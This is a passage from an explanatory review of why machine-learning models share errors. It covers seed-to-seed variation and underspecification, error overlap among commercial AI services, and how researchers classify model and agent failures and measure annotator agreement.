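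A faulty answer key would also push every model's error in the same direction. To look for such faults, the researchers flagged 29 questions (5.5% of the test) where the models largely agreed with one another but differed from the marked answer by a factor of about 30 or more. The researchers could independently check the answers to four of these, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were poorly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the models' average error per question by only 5.3%.

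This audit would miss a faulty answer key if the models disagreed. It also flags questions where all the models share a false belief, so removing the flagged questions could discard real shared errors. Neither limitation probably explains a correlation above 0.6, but the result applies to fairly small models without extended reasoning.

### Does it help to mix model families?

If shared errors came mainly from one company's data or methods, a second opinion from another company's model should catch many of them. How much it helps depends on accuracy as well as correlation. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between these errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

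p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected from independent errors, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36. The share of false claims that both accept is then 9.8% (0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16). Replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family, with ρ at 0.26, lowers this share to 8.2%. If the replacement instead accepts 25% of false claims, the share is 9.5%, and most of that reduction is lost.

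Gorbett and colleagues found similarly small benefits in 15 open models from five families. They took each model's answers from a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true claims from false ones using the numbers the model computes internally. The table shows the averages for two kinds of probe.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, mass-mean probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
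| False claims both accept, mass-mean probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, logistic probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, logistic probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

With both kinds of probe, mixing families made the errors less correlated but barely changed the joint error rate. Two families contained only one model each, and those models were less accurate than average. When they were excluded, mixing families still lowered the joint rate by only about one percentage point with one probe and not at all with the other. The joint rate varied far more between individual pairs, from 0.5% to 29%.

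Improving accuracy had a clearer effect. Gorbett and colleagues adjusted the models' own yes-or-no answers to accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3% of false claims with these answers and 9.1% with the probes. The overlap expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

The study also provides evidence that faulty labels are not the main source of the correlation. Mislabelled claims make two accurate models appear to err together, so if they were the main source, correlations should be highest where the labels are worst. With the mass-mean probes, the correlation was 0.36 on a set of simple, carefully checked statements and 0.19 on TruthfulQA, which has the least reliable labels.

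### Training text, training methods or the questions?

Much of the overlap must come from something that models from different companies share. In Kohli's study, pairs of models from the same developer had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different developers. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all between models from different companies, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost no difference between pairs from the same family (0.833) and other pairs (0.825). A company's own methods can add to the overlap, as Kim and colleagues found and the clusters on the Hugging Face leaderboard suggest, but they do not seem to be the main cause.

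Similar training methods may contribute to shared errors, but the best-controlled evidence, which comes from image classifiers, suggests their role is small. Meding and colleagues trained variants of one network on the same pictures, changing one thing at a time, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the random starting values. Kappa stayed around 0.7 whichever they changed. Changing the architecture reduced the overlap no more than small random variations in the hardware's calculations did. The training and test pictures are therefore likelier causes. None of the language-model studies described here varied the training this way.

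The construction of the questions affects the results. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) estimated how sharply each mathematics question separates strong models from weak ones (aᵢ in the earlier formula) when the same questions are translated into different languages. The estimates had an average correlation of only 0.10 between languages, so this property depends mostly on the wording, not the mathematics. But that is different from how often models fail on a question, so the result does not show that wording causes the shared errors.

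Common training text is the most natural explanation for models that make the same numerical error in the same direction, since they may have learned the same false or misleading facts. Fortuna and Bertalanič list it as one possible cause, along with how the questions were constructed and errors in the answer key, and say that their correlations cannot distinguish between these causes. Rewording each question could help, because errors caused by a misleading phrase should often disappear, while those caused by a false fact should remain. Kohli reworded the instructions but not the questions, and the nine models remained equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

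## Do failures persist when a model is retrained or updated?

Retraining a model may remove an error, even one that other models share. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the language model BERT 100 times to answer MNLI's inference questions. Every run started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the last layer.

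Across training runs, BERT's accuracy on ordinary test questions ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. The runs differed far more on HANS, a test in which a hypothesis can reuse the premise's words without following from it. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor"), accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. A researcher who trained BERT only once might have found a model that got every one of these swapped pairs wrong, or one that got most of them right.

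Other weaknesses hardly varied. The table shows accuracy over the 100 runs on four kinds of sentence pair where the hypothesis does not follow.

| Premise and false conclusion | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap: "The senators mentioned the artist", so the artist mentioned the senators | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase: "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors", so the doctors saw the manager | 4% | 41% | 76% |
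| Passive: "The senators were helped by the managers", so the senators helped the managers | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Either-or: "The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author", so the athletes saw the author | 0% | 0% | 3% |

Every run got at least 96% of the passives wrong. The same training recipe therefore produced one failure that depended on chance and another that was practically certain to occur.

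Of the 9,815 ordinary questions, all 100 runs answered the same 6,526 correctly and the same 526 incorrectly. Those 526 made up about a third of each run's errors. Some of the 526 had doubtful labels, while others required counting or knowledge of the world.

### Underspecification

A training recipe is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on a same-distribution test but behave differently elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues distinguish this from a structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong rule. The cow and camel example was structural, because the background predicted the label better than the animal's shape did. Every model trained well on those pictures should have the same defect, whereas defects caused by underspecification should vary from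 run to run.

Their simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate β and stays infectious for D days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D,

so early case counts reveal only this difference. Suppose infections grow by 0.2 per day. That fits β = 1.2 with D = 1, and it fits β = 0.3 with D = 10 equally well. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 1.5% of the population is infected at once in the first case and 30% in the second. A program that fits the early data will return one of these answers, or something in between, depending on where its search starts.

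Nobody can list all the equally good versions of a large neural network, so D'Amour and colleagues sampled them. They retrained each model several times, changing little more than the random seed, and confirmed that the versions scored about the same on the ordinary test. Then they ran stress tests on properties that matter in use, looking for differences between the versions that were large, not predicted by the ordinary score, and greater than random scatter in the errors.

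The image-recognition experiments used 50 copies of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 30 fine-tuned copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on about 300 million pictures. The table gives their average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets, both in percentage points.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
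| Heavily pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast altered | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Brightness altered | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet: familiar objects in unusual settings | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict its score on altered ones, so choosing the copy with the best ordinary score would not have helped. BiT was much more accurate throughout, but its copies still differed. The variation depended heavily on the kind of alteration, and changing the brightness produced little of it.

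Such differences could affect patients, as a study of hospital records by D'Amour and colleagues shows. Using records from 703,782 patients, they trained 15 networks to predict acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead, with five seeds for each of three designs. Doctors tend to order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who worry them, so a network can use the timing and choice of tests as a shortcut. When the researchers shifted the recorded time of day and removed blood tests not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the networks' scores fell and spread further apart. Two networks that differed only in their seed each changed many decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times.

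Variation between runs is good evidence that the data did not force the models to use a shortcut. Failure in every run is weaker evidence that the data did force it, because a strong simplicity bias can also make every run fail in the same way. For example, all of BERT's runs failed on passives, but the training data may not have rewarded that failure.

### How much of the variation is noise?

Two trained copies of a model can score differently on a test because the test is small. Jordan trained one recipe 60,000 times and split the CIFAR-10 test pictures into two halves to check whether random seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on one half was only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other.

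Jordan also estimated how much accuracy would vary on an unlimited supply of similar pictures. The calculation subtracts the variance that independent errors would produce from the variance observed on the test. The two standard deviations were 0.145 and 0.149 percentage points, which leaves

√(0.149² − 0.145²) ≈ 0.03.

Real differences between fully trained copies were therefore tiny on same-distribution data, and ImageNet gave a similar figure (0.034). On ImageNet-Sketch, a shifted test set of drawings, the figure was 0.257, more than seven times as large. At that level, about one pair in every 50 runs would differ by more than a percentage point. Jordan could not explain why real variation appears when the data shift.

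Fine-tuning can be unstable even without a distribution shift. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the true standard deviation between runs was 0.21 points for the smaller version of BERT and 2.08 points for the larger one.

D'Amour and colleagues retrained a detector of diabetic eye disease ten times and found that AUC varied more between copies on pictures from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the ordinary test. Two of the copies gave probabilities that were about as reliable as each other's on the four familiar camera types, but not on the new one. Copies of a model for skin conditions also varied in accuracy on some skin types, but sampling noise could explain most of that variation. Medical studies often have too few patients to separate such noise from real differences.

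In *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025) examined how such variation affects claims that one medical imaging method beats another. They collected published results for tasks such as outlining brain tumours and detecting pancreatic cancer. The standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales from 0 to 1, and they took 0.01 as typical.

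Suppose two methods' scores each have a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds, and a single run of method A beats a single run of method B by 0.01. The difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √(0.01² + 0.01²) = 0.014. Even with unlimited test data, there is about a 24% chance that B is the better method on average. The difference would have to be about 0.023 to reduce that chance to 5%. With realistic test sets, Sanchez and colleagues found that a difference usually had to exceed 0.03.

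Their figures may overstate the problem, since the seed studies tested on only 16 to 188 cases. Jordan's results suggest that some of the variation would disappear in a larger test. Sanchez and colleagues also expect the overall variation to shrink with more data, but say it may remain substantial within subgroups of patients.

Similar scores across seeds do not prove that the seed doesn't matter. *Eddeep* (2026) used six seeds to train a network that corrects distortions in brain scans. One run took 47 rounds of training to start improving, compared with 4 to 12 for most of the others, but all six ended with nearly the same validation loss. This suggests that the seed matters little for similar scans. However, an underspecified training recipe would also produce equal losses, so only a test on scans that differ from the training data could rule out differences there.

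### A few recurring solutions

The 100 BERT runs did not scatter evenly between good and bad. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared them by blending pairs of networks. If θ_A and θ_B are the lists of numbers inside two trained networks, a blend is

θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

where α runs from 0 to 1. The researchers measured the loss of each blend on ordinary MNLI questions. When both networks did well on HANS, or both did badly, the loss stayed low all the way. When one did well and the other badly, the loss rose in between, like a ridge between two valleys.

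Clustering the networks by the height of these ridges gave two groups, and a network's group predicted its HANS score well. Networks in the smaller group treated a sentence as an unordered collection of words. Those in the larger group were sensitive to grammar but tended to accept any complete clause of the premise as a valid conclusion, which is also a shortcut. The seed therefore influenced which shortcut a network learned and how strongly the network relied on it.

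Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in models that detect duplicate questions. As training continued, networks near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger group, while those deep inside either group became more firmly settled there. This suggests that training has a few typical outcomes, but the groups are not perfectly uniform, since networks near the boundary behaved a little like members of the other group.

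Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, located the difference inside the networks. They took the ten BERT runs that scored highest on swaps and similar sentence pairs and the ten that scored lowest, then joined the early layers of one run to the later layers of another. Joining a high scorer to a low scorer had little effect if the join fell within the first three quarters of the layers. Later joins sharply reduced accuracy, but only when they combined a high scorer with a low scorer. The networks had apparently built similar general features and then used them differently, though their early layers were similar partly because all the runs shared the same pretraining.

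D'Amour and colleagues also repeated the pretraining, training a larger BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuning each version 20 times. Both stages affected the scores on HANS, so McCoy and colleagues may have understated the variation by using a single pretrained network.

### Recent tests on language models

The largest recent experiment, Yang and Park's *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), varied the pretraining seed across 278 small language models. The models learned from statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, but never saw the cities' coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines connecting cities. Each fine-tuning example used cities only from the Americas or only from the rest of the world, and the shifted test mixed the two.

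The final pretraining losses fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on mixed questions ranged from 7% to 50%. Most models failed to generalize. Only 15 reached 30%, and 216 scored at or below the level the researchers treated as failure. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss were among those 15. Changing the fine-tuning seed mattered much less, except for models near the threshold.

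Yang and Park also manipulated the suspected cause, each model's internal representation of the cities. They trained the internal activity of two unsuccessful models to resemble that of a successful one. After fine-tuning, accuracy on mixed questions rose to 28% and 27%. Training the unsuccessful models to imitate the successful model's outputs instead left them at about 7%. The models' internal representations therefore affected what they could learn later, even though their outputs had looked much the same. The researchers could not identify which property of a representation made the difference.

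The effect was smaller in Pythia, a family of public language models with ten versions that differ only in random seed. After fine-tuning on facts about invented people, the versions with 160 million parameters correctly combined two facts in 21–32% of new cases, and those with 410 million did so in 30–54%.

Few developers pretrain a larger model more than once, because each run is expensive. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for 3-billion-parameter models trained from three seeds, with and without an extra early stage of training on artificial data. The ordinary models' average score on standard tasks varied by only 0.5 points across seeds, and the extra stage raised it by 1.7 to 1.9 points every time. On a grammar test, its effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points. One seed would have been enough to detect the general benefit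 but could have given the wrong sign for the effect on grammar.

Some differences between training runs may be smaller in larger models. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from different seeds. The probabilities diverged during part of the training, then became more similar again in all but the smallest models, and did so faster in larger ones. Agreement was weaker on rare words than on common ones. Models that make similar predictions on typical text can still behave differently under stress tests, as the BERT runs showed.

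### Commercial services over three years

Users of a commercial service get its updates without seeing how the developer made them. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) analysed the answers that nine systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM gave on 11 datasets each year from 2020 to 2022. Three of the systems recognized spoken commands, three recognized emotions in faces, and three judged whether a text was positive or negative.

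On DIGIT, a set of 2,000 recordings of spoken digits, Microsoft's system had an error rate of 21.7%, IBM's 25.9% and Google's 47.2%. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on

0.217 × 0.259 × 0.472 = 2.7%

of the recordings, or about 53. They actually all failed on 12.9%, or about 258. More than half of the errors of the best system were therefore on recordings that defeated the other two as well, and a user who switched services would not have escaped them. The next table compares DIGIT with one dataset from each of the other tasks.

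| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | All wrong if independent | All wrong in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| WAIMAI (customer reviews) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

On all 11 datasets, the systems all failed on the same input more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Some of this excess could arise because some inputs are harder than others. On one set of faces, the systems failed together more often on pictures whose ten human labellers disagreed, but they also failed together on some pictures with unanimous labels. Toups and colleagues calculated that a simple split into easy and hard inputs would fit the data only if roughly a quarter of the inputs were several times as error-prone as average. They could not test whether shared training data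 or designs contributed, because the companies disclosed too little.

To study updates, Toups and colleagues selected every case in which a system's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point from one year to the next. On average, inputs that both competitors also got wrong accounted for 27% of the errors the system could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct. Shared errors were therefore about a third as likely to be corrected as the system's other errors.

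Amazon's update between 2020 and 2021 gave its system a net gain of 303 correct answers on the WAIMAI reviews. The update fixed errors on 78 reviews that both competitors had also got wrong, but it introduced errors on 78 others that both competitors got wrong, so the number of reviews that all three systems got wrong did not fall. The 78 fixed errors were 11.6% of all those fixed, which implies that the update fixed about 670 errors and introduced about 370. An error was about six times as likely to disappear if both competitors had the right answer as if both were wrong.

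In a separate comparison without updates, Toups and colleagues had two models and two dermatologists classify 656 pictures of skin lesions as malignant or benign. On the darkest skin, both models misclassified the same picture 8.2 percentage points more often than would be expected if their errors were independent. On the lightest skin, they did so 1.5 points less often than expected. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did, but the overlap did not vary significantly with skin tone. The models' excess of shared errors disappeared on pictures that both dermatologists classified correctly, which suggests that the difficulty of the pictures partly explains it.

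### Stable patterns in unstable models

The results from the BERT runs and the commercial services are consistent with each other if a training recipe determines how likely each error is and chance determines which errors a particular model makes. Let ε be the probability that a new training run gets a given input wrong. For the ordinary MNLI questions, ε was close to 1 for the 526 that every run missed and close to 0 for the 6,526 that every run answered correctly. For the remaining 2,763, ε was in between, and each run missed a different subset of them.

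This could also explain the slow progress on shared errors. If a company retrains its system with a new seed and changes nothing else, errors with ε near 1 will remain, about half of those with ε near 0.5 will disappear, and new errors will replace them on other inputs. If competitors' systems have trouble with similar inputs, the errors common to all of them will mostly be those with ε near 1. Updates could therefore leave shared errors in place even if developers aren't neglecting them. Toups and colleagues had no plain retraining to compare with the updates, so they could not tell how many of the 670 corrections came from real improvement. Wrong labels would also look like persistent shared errors.

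On shifted tests, chance affects whole groups of inputs together. If each run's answers to swapped sentences were independent of one another, accuracy on 100 such sentences would have a standard deviation of at most 5 percentage points between runs, and less on a larger test. McCoy and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 17 points. A run that missed one swapped sentence was therefore more likely to miss others, as expected if chance decided which rule the network learned.

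A pattern can also appear in every model but vary in strength. D'Amour and colleagues tested 100 BERT models on sentences where a pronoun could refer to a person's occupation. Grammar and context were enough to determine the answer. The models' accuracy on ordinary sentences was between 96.0% and 96.5%, but gender stereotypes influenced all of them to some extent. The correlation between their preferences and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

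*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned several language models on ordinary instruction data, using five random seeds for each combination of model and dataset. Harmful answers became substantially more common in every case, but the size of the increase varied with the seed. One small Llama model's harmfulness score ended at 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. A developer could expect fine-tuning to weaken safety, but would have to test each new version to learn by how much.

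## Do people who sort failures arrive at the same types?

If recurring failures fall into distinct types, people who sort them independently should produce similar lists. But published classifications differ a great deal, partly because people made them for different purposes.

### What the published schemes sort by

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures by whether an adversary intended them. It lists 11 kinds of attack and six kinds of unintended failure, to give engineers, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. When noise in an X-ray makes a model call a healthy scan abnormal, the failure is a "perturbation attack" if an attacker added the noise and a "common corruption" if the noise came from a poor scan. The model may have the same weakness in both cases, but a hospital would respond differently to an attacker than to a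 bad scanner.

Other schemes classify failures by the mistake that caused them. Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues read 1,059 bug reports, code changes and programming questions, then interviewed 20 researchers and practitioners, for *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2020). Their scheme has 92 narrow categories under five broad ones. Raji and colleagues sorted their 283 reported cases into four categories: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures such as overstated claims.

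The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm from AI systems in use. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) label the database's entries with the system's goal, the methods it uses and the technical causes of the failure. An incident can have several causes, each marked "known" or "potential".

MAST, a 2025 scheme for systems in which several language-model agents work together, sorts 14 failure modes into three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking the result. The accompanying collection contains 1,642 traces, or records of what the agents wrote and did.

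The table shows where the pneumonia classifier that recognized hospitals would probably go in each scheme, judging by the headings and definitions.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Place for the pneumonia classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Siva Kumar and colleagues | Whether an adversary intended the failure | Unintended: "distributional shifts" or "incomplete testing" |
| Humbatova and colleagues | The mistake in building the model | Unrepresentative training data |
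| Raji and colleagues | Where the failure arose | "Design failures" or "robustness issues" |
| Pittaras and McGregor | Technical causes | "Distributional bias", perhaps with other causes |
| MAST | What went wrong in the agents' work | None, since it has no agents |

These placements don't contradict one another, because each scheme sorts by a different property. But nobody can convert a count of failures under one scheme into a count under another. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) warns that errors, harms, risks and failures of function are not interchangeable units. More seriously, the classifier fits two headings within a single scheme, so two careful people could file it differently.

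A failure's class can also change even if the model stays the same. Scott and Yampolskiy (2019), in *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures*, call a failure "accidental" if nobody could reasonably have foreseen it and "negligent" if someone could have. A developer who repeated the pneumonia classifier's mistake today would probably be negligent, because researchers have published the problem. Scott and Yampolskiy concede that such judgments vary from person to person.

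### How often annotators agree

Researchers test whether categories have clear boundaries by having several annotators label the same cases separately and counting how often the labels match. The raw percentage of matches is misleading when one label is much more common than the others, because annotators then agree on most cases by chance. Researchers therefore use kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, as in the comparisons of models' errors. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend this correction to more than two annotators.

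In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs Do Not Guarantee Generalizable Results* (2025), three language models rejected one label for nearly every answer, so their raw agreement was high. Their kappas were low because they disagreed about which few answers should get the label.

The same caution applies to the figures from Humbatova and colleagues. At least two people labelled each of the 1,059 items, a third joined if they disagreed, and the whole team had to settle only 111 items (10.5%). But only 149 items (14%) concerned faults specific to deep learning, and two people who each marked a random 14% of the items as relevant would agree about relevance 76% of the time. Annotators could also see the labels their colleagues had already created, which made matching names more likely.

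Siva Kumar and colleagues give no agreement figure, though they revised their scheme after testing it with 23 outside partners and others. MAST's developers reported a kappa of 0.88 between expert annotators, reached over repeated rounds of labelling and revision. They also built a language-model annotator, which matched the experts with 94% accuracy and a kappa of 0.77, according to *Ask Your Advisor* (2026). If that accuracy is the raw agreement used to calculate that kappa, chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement.

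Later studies of agent systems measured agreement before the annotators discussed their answers. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people assigned 536 failures to four categories that can overlap. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators identified the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) reports agreement among four experts on "grounding", which fails when, for example, an agent assumes something without checking it with its partner.

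| Study | What annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Repair or Resample?* | Full set of categories | 0.574 |
| *Repair or Resample?* | Weakest single category | 0.374 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Agent responsible | 0.72 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Decisive step | 0.64 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Grounding | 0.398 |

The second study's figures are alphas and the others are Fleiss' kappas. All are lower than MAST's 0.88, but the tasks differ, and MAST's annotators had refined the definitions together. Discussion can produce agreement however much annotators disagree at first, and those in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* were unanimous by the end.

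In *Repair or Resample?*, all three annotators agreed on the step where a run failed in 74% of cases, but on the set of failure categories in only 52%. The second figure requires an exact match on four categories, which is a demanding standard. The weakest category, repeated or stalled progress, accounted for 86 of the 123 category labels added in the final annotation, so annotators had often overlooked it at first. The researchers wrote an explicit rule for when to apply it.

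*MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models acting as judges could also disagree about the detailed cause of a failure, even when they received the same inputs and definitions.

### The same labels or the same scheme?

High agreement shows that people can apply a category consistently, but the category need not be a type. Annotators could sort failures by day of the week with a kappa of 1, and a developer would learn nothing about the causes from that sorting. A better test would be to give the same failures to several groups, let each devise its own categories, and compare the results. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment for machine-learning failures.

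The closest evidence from people is a comparison of schemes that different teams made from different data. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) sorted failures of language-model agents into six clusters and found that earlier schemes overlapped with them. Two lists of tool-use errors, with four and seven categories, largely fitted a single cluster, and MAST's three groups corresponded closely to two others. *Beyond the Leaderboard* treats this convergence as better evidence than any one team's internal consistency.

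However, a single team drew the clusters and did the matching, and it acknowledges that another team might have drawn the boundaries differently. The clusters also follow the stages of an agent's work, including planning and tool use, which a team could list from the agent's design before seeing any failures. Agreement on broad headings may therefore come from how people build agents rather than from how the errors divide.

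People who sort failures also borrow from one another's schemes, which makes later agreement less informative. Humbatova and colleagues describe a software-bug study whose list of root causes came from an earlier team. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents the company's newer scheme as a continuation of its 2019 work.

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, tested how much the categories depend on the task. The group, which includes developers of MAST, wrote a program called AdaMAST that uses language models to create failure categories from a system's own traces. They applied it in six domains, including competitive programming, science questions and a simulated marketplace. On average, two domains' lists shared 14% of all the categories that appeared in either list. Two lists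 of 20 categories with that overlap would share about five.

When the researchers compared only broad families, such as repeating the same action or breaking a required format, the overlap rose to 0.50. Some of this overlap may come from the program, because a language model suggests general categories before looking for evidence of them in individual traces. The experiment also used the same sorter on different tasks, so it cannot show whether two independent groups would agree. Cemri and colleagues reject the idea of "a hidden ground-truth taxonomy waiting to be recovered".

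Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether different sorters agree. Four experts had labelled failures in 117 traces using 20 handwritten categories. Cemri and colleagues asked a panel of language models to label the same traces using either those categories or AdaMAST's. At the level of broad areas, the panel's agreement with the experts (kappa) was 0.516 with the handwritten categories and 0.682 with AdaMAST's. AdaMAST's categories therefore corresponded fairly well to the experts' broad areas, but this result depends on how the researchers matched the two sets of categories, and it does not extend to the finer categories.

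A scheme for sorting failures can be useful even if it is not the only sensible one. A coding agent solved 25 of 50 programming tasks without reflecting on its work, 30 when it wrote free-form criticism of its work, 34 when it checked its work against MAST's list of failure types, and 35 when it used AdaMAST's list. The two lists are different but helped about equally, in a single run of each, so the improvement is not evidence that either list divides failures correctly.

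### Automatic grouping of robot failures

Automatic methods can sort far more failures than people can read. The slice discovery programs described earlier group inputs. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025) instead use a four-step method to group explanations of what went wrong.

1. Select the video frames around a robot's failure that differ noticeably from one another.
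2. Ask a model that takes pictures and text to explain the failure.
3. Ask a language model to group all the explanations, using several wordings of the request, and then combine the resulting lists into one.
4. Assign each failure to the categories that fit, and flag those that fit none.

The researchers tested the explanations on kitchen tasks where experts had recorded why each failure happened. Another language model judged that the explanations matched the experts' reasons in 76% of 100 simulated failures and 57% of 30 real ones. Many of the real failures were therefore grouped using doubtful explanations, and a category built from such explanations may reflect how the model tends to explain failures more than what the robot did wrong.

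The grouping method also affects the categories. A standard text-clustering program, given the same explanations, apparently grouped failures by what the robot was handling, since one group's keywords included "bread", "slice" and "toaster". Gupta and colleagues' method instead separated errors of perception, planning and control, which are more useful categories to an engineer. But its grouping is sensitive to the wording of the request, so even one model can produce different categories from the same explanations. The researchers combined several lists for this reason.

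### Sorting by the smallest repair

Some researchers define categories by what would fix the failure. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) separates failures that look alike if they differ in cause, remedy or the signal that reveals them. It also classifies each failure in a report separately. Of the 467 bug reports and code changes that described relevant failures, 301 contained more than one, so a single label for each report would have missed many failures.

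In *Embodied Turing Machines*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents write programs that control a simulated two-armed robot, with no AI model making decisions while the robot works. The programs succeeded in 70.24% of attempts across 42 tasks. To classify a failure, the researchers read the record from the start, found the first error from which the robot never recovered, and asked what smallest change would have prevented it. This put each classified failure in exactly one of four classes.

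- Perception errors come from a wrong measurement. The program recognized a dartboard as a headset.
- Contact errors come from too crude a description of how the robot is touching an object. A shirt slipped out of its grip.
- Incomplete logic means that a necessary step is missing. A program stopped after one push, although its own check showed that a cube was still turned.
- Poor code design covers rules that work only in familiar cases. A fixed size limit made a program ignore a small watch.

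Perception and contact errors made up 62% of the failures, and the two kinds of programming error made up 37%. Another result allows a rough check of this split. The same program succeeded in 63% of episodes when it measured its surroundings and in 83% when it received exact values from the simulator. Exact values cut the failure rate from 37% to 17%, a fall of 54%. That is not far from the 62% that Hu and colleagues attributed to measurement, though the two figures may cover different episodes, and exact values may not prevent every contact error.

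A developer can test this kind of class by making the change and rerunning the task. But Hu and colleagues call their labels "judgement" and give neither an agreement figure nor a scale for comparing the size of two changes. Either a better description of cloth or an instruction to grasp again might have saved the shirt, yet these changes belong to different classes. The classes also depend on which repairs were allowed, because the researchers ruled out changes that needed a new sensor or motor.

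The smallest repair for the pneumonia classifier also depends on what someone wants to fix. If they want to remove the advantage the model gets from recognizing the hospital, they can train it on data with equal pneumonia rates at each hospital, and the failure is a data problem. It is a testing problem if they want to correct the misleadingly high combined score, which they can do without changing the model by reporting accuracy separately for each hospital.

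### What reported incidents leave out

A classification built from reported incidents can include only what people notice, report and describe in enough detail. Pittaras and McGregor note that aviation has a long history of mandatory incident reports with analysis, whereas AI had no such requirement when they wrote in 2022. Outsiders seldom know exactly why an AI system failed. In the first 41 incidents that Pittaras and McGregor classified, annotators gave an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident and marked 51% of all labels as only "potential". The system's goal is nearly always known. If it was known in every incident, about 61% of the remaining labels, which cover methods and causes, were only "potential".

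Uneven reporting can also distort how common each category appears. Suppose two kinds of failure each happen 1,000 times, but people report 10% of one kind and 1% of the other. The collection would contain 100 of the first and 10 of the second, so the first would seem ten times as common. Collecting more reports in the same way would not correct the ratio.

Some categories may be missing. Humbatova and colleagues stopped labelling written sources when the sixth round produced no new broad categories, but their interviews then added 27 of the final 92 narrow categories. One likely reason is that the researchers had included programming questions only if they had an accepted answer, which favours faults that someone had already solved. They later surveyed 21 other developers about 15 categories, and for 13 of these, at least half the developers had encountered the faults. This confirms that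 the faults occur, but not that the boundaries between categories are right.

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* notes that public collections are especially inconsistent in recording how people and AI systems interacted, so they only weakly support categories based on that interaction.

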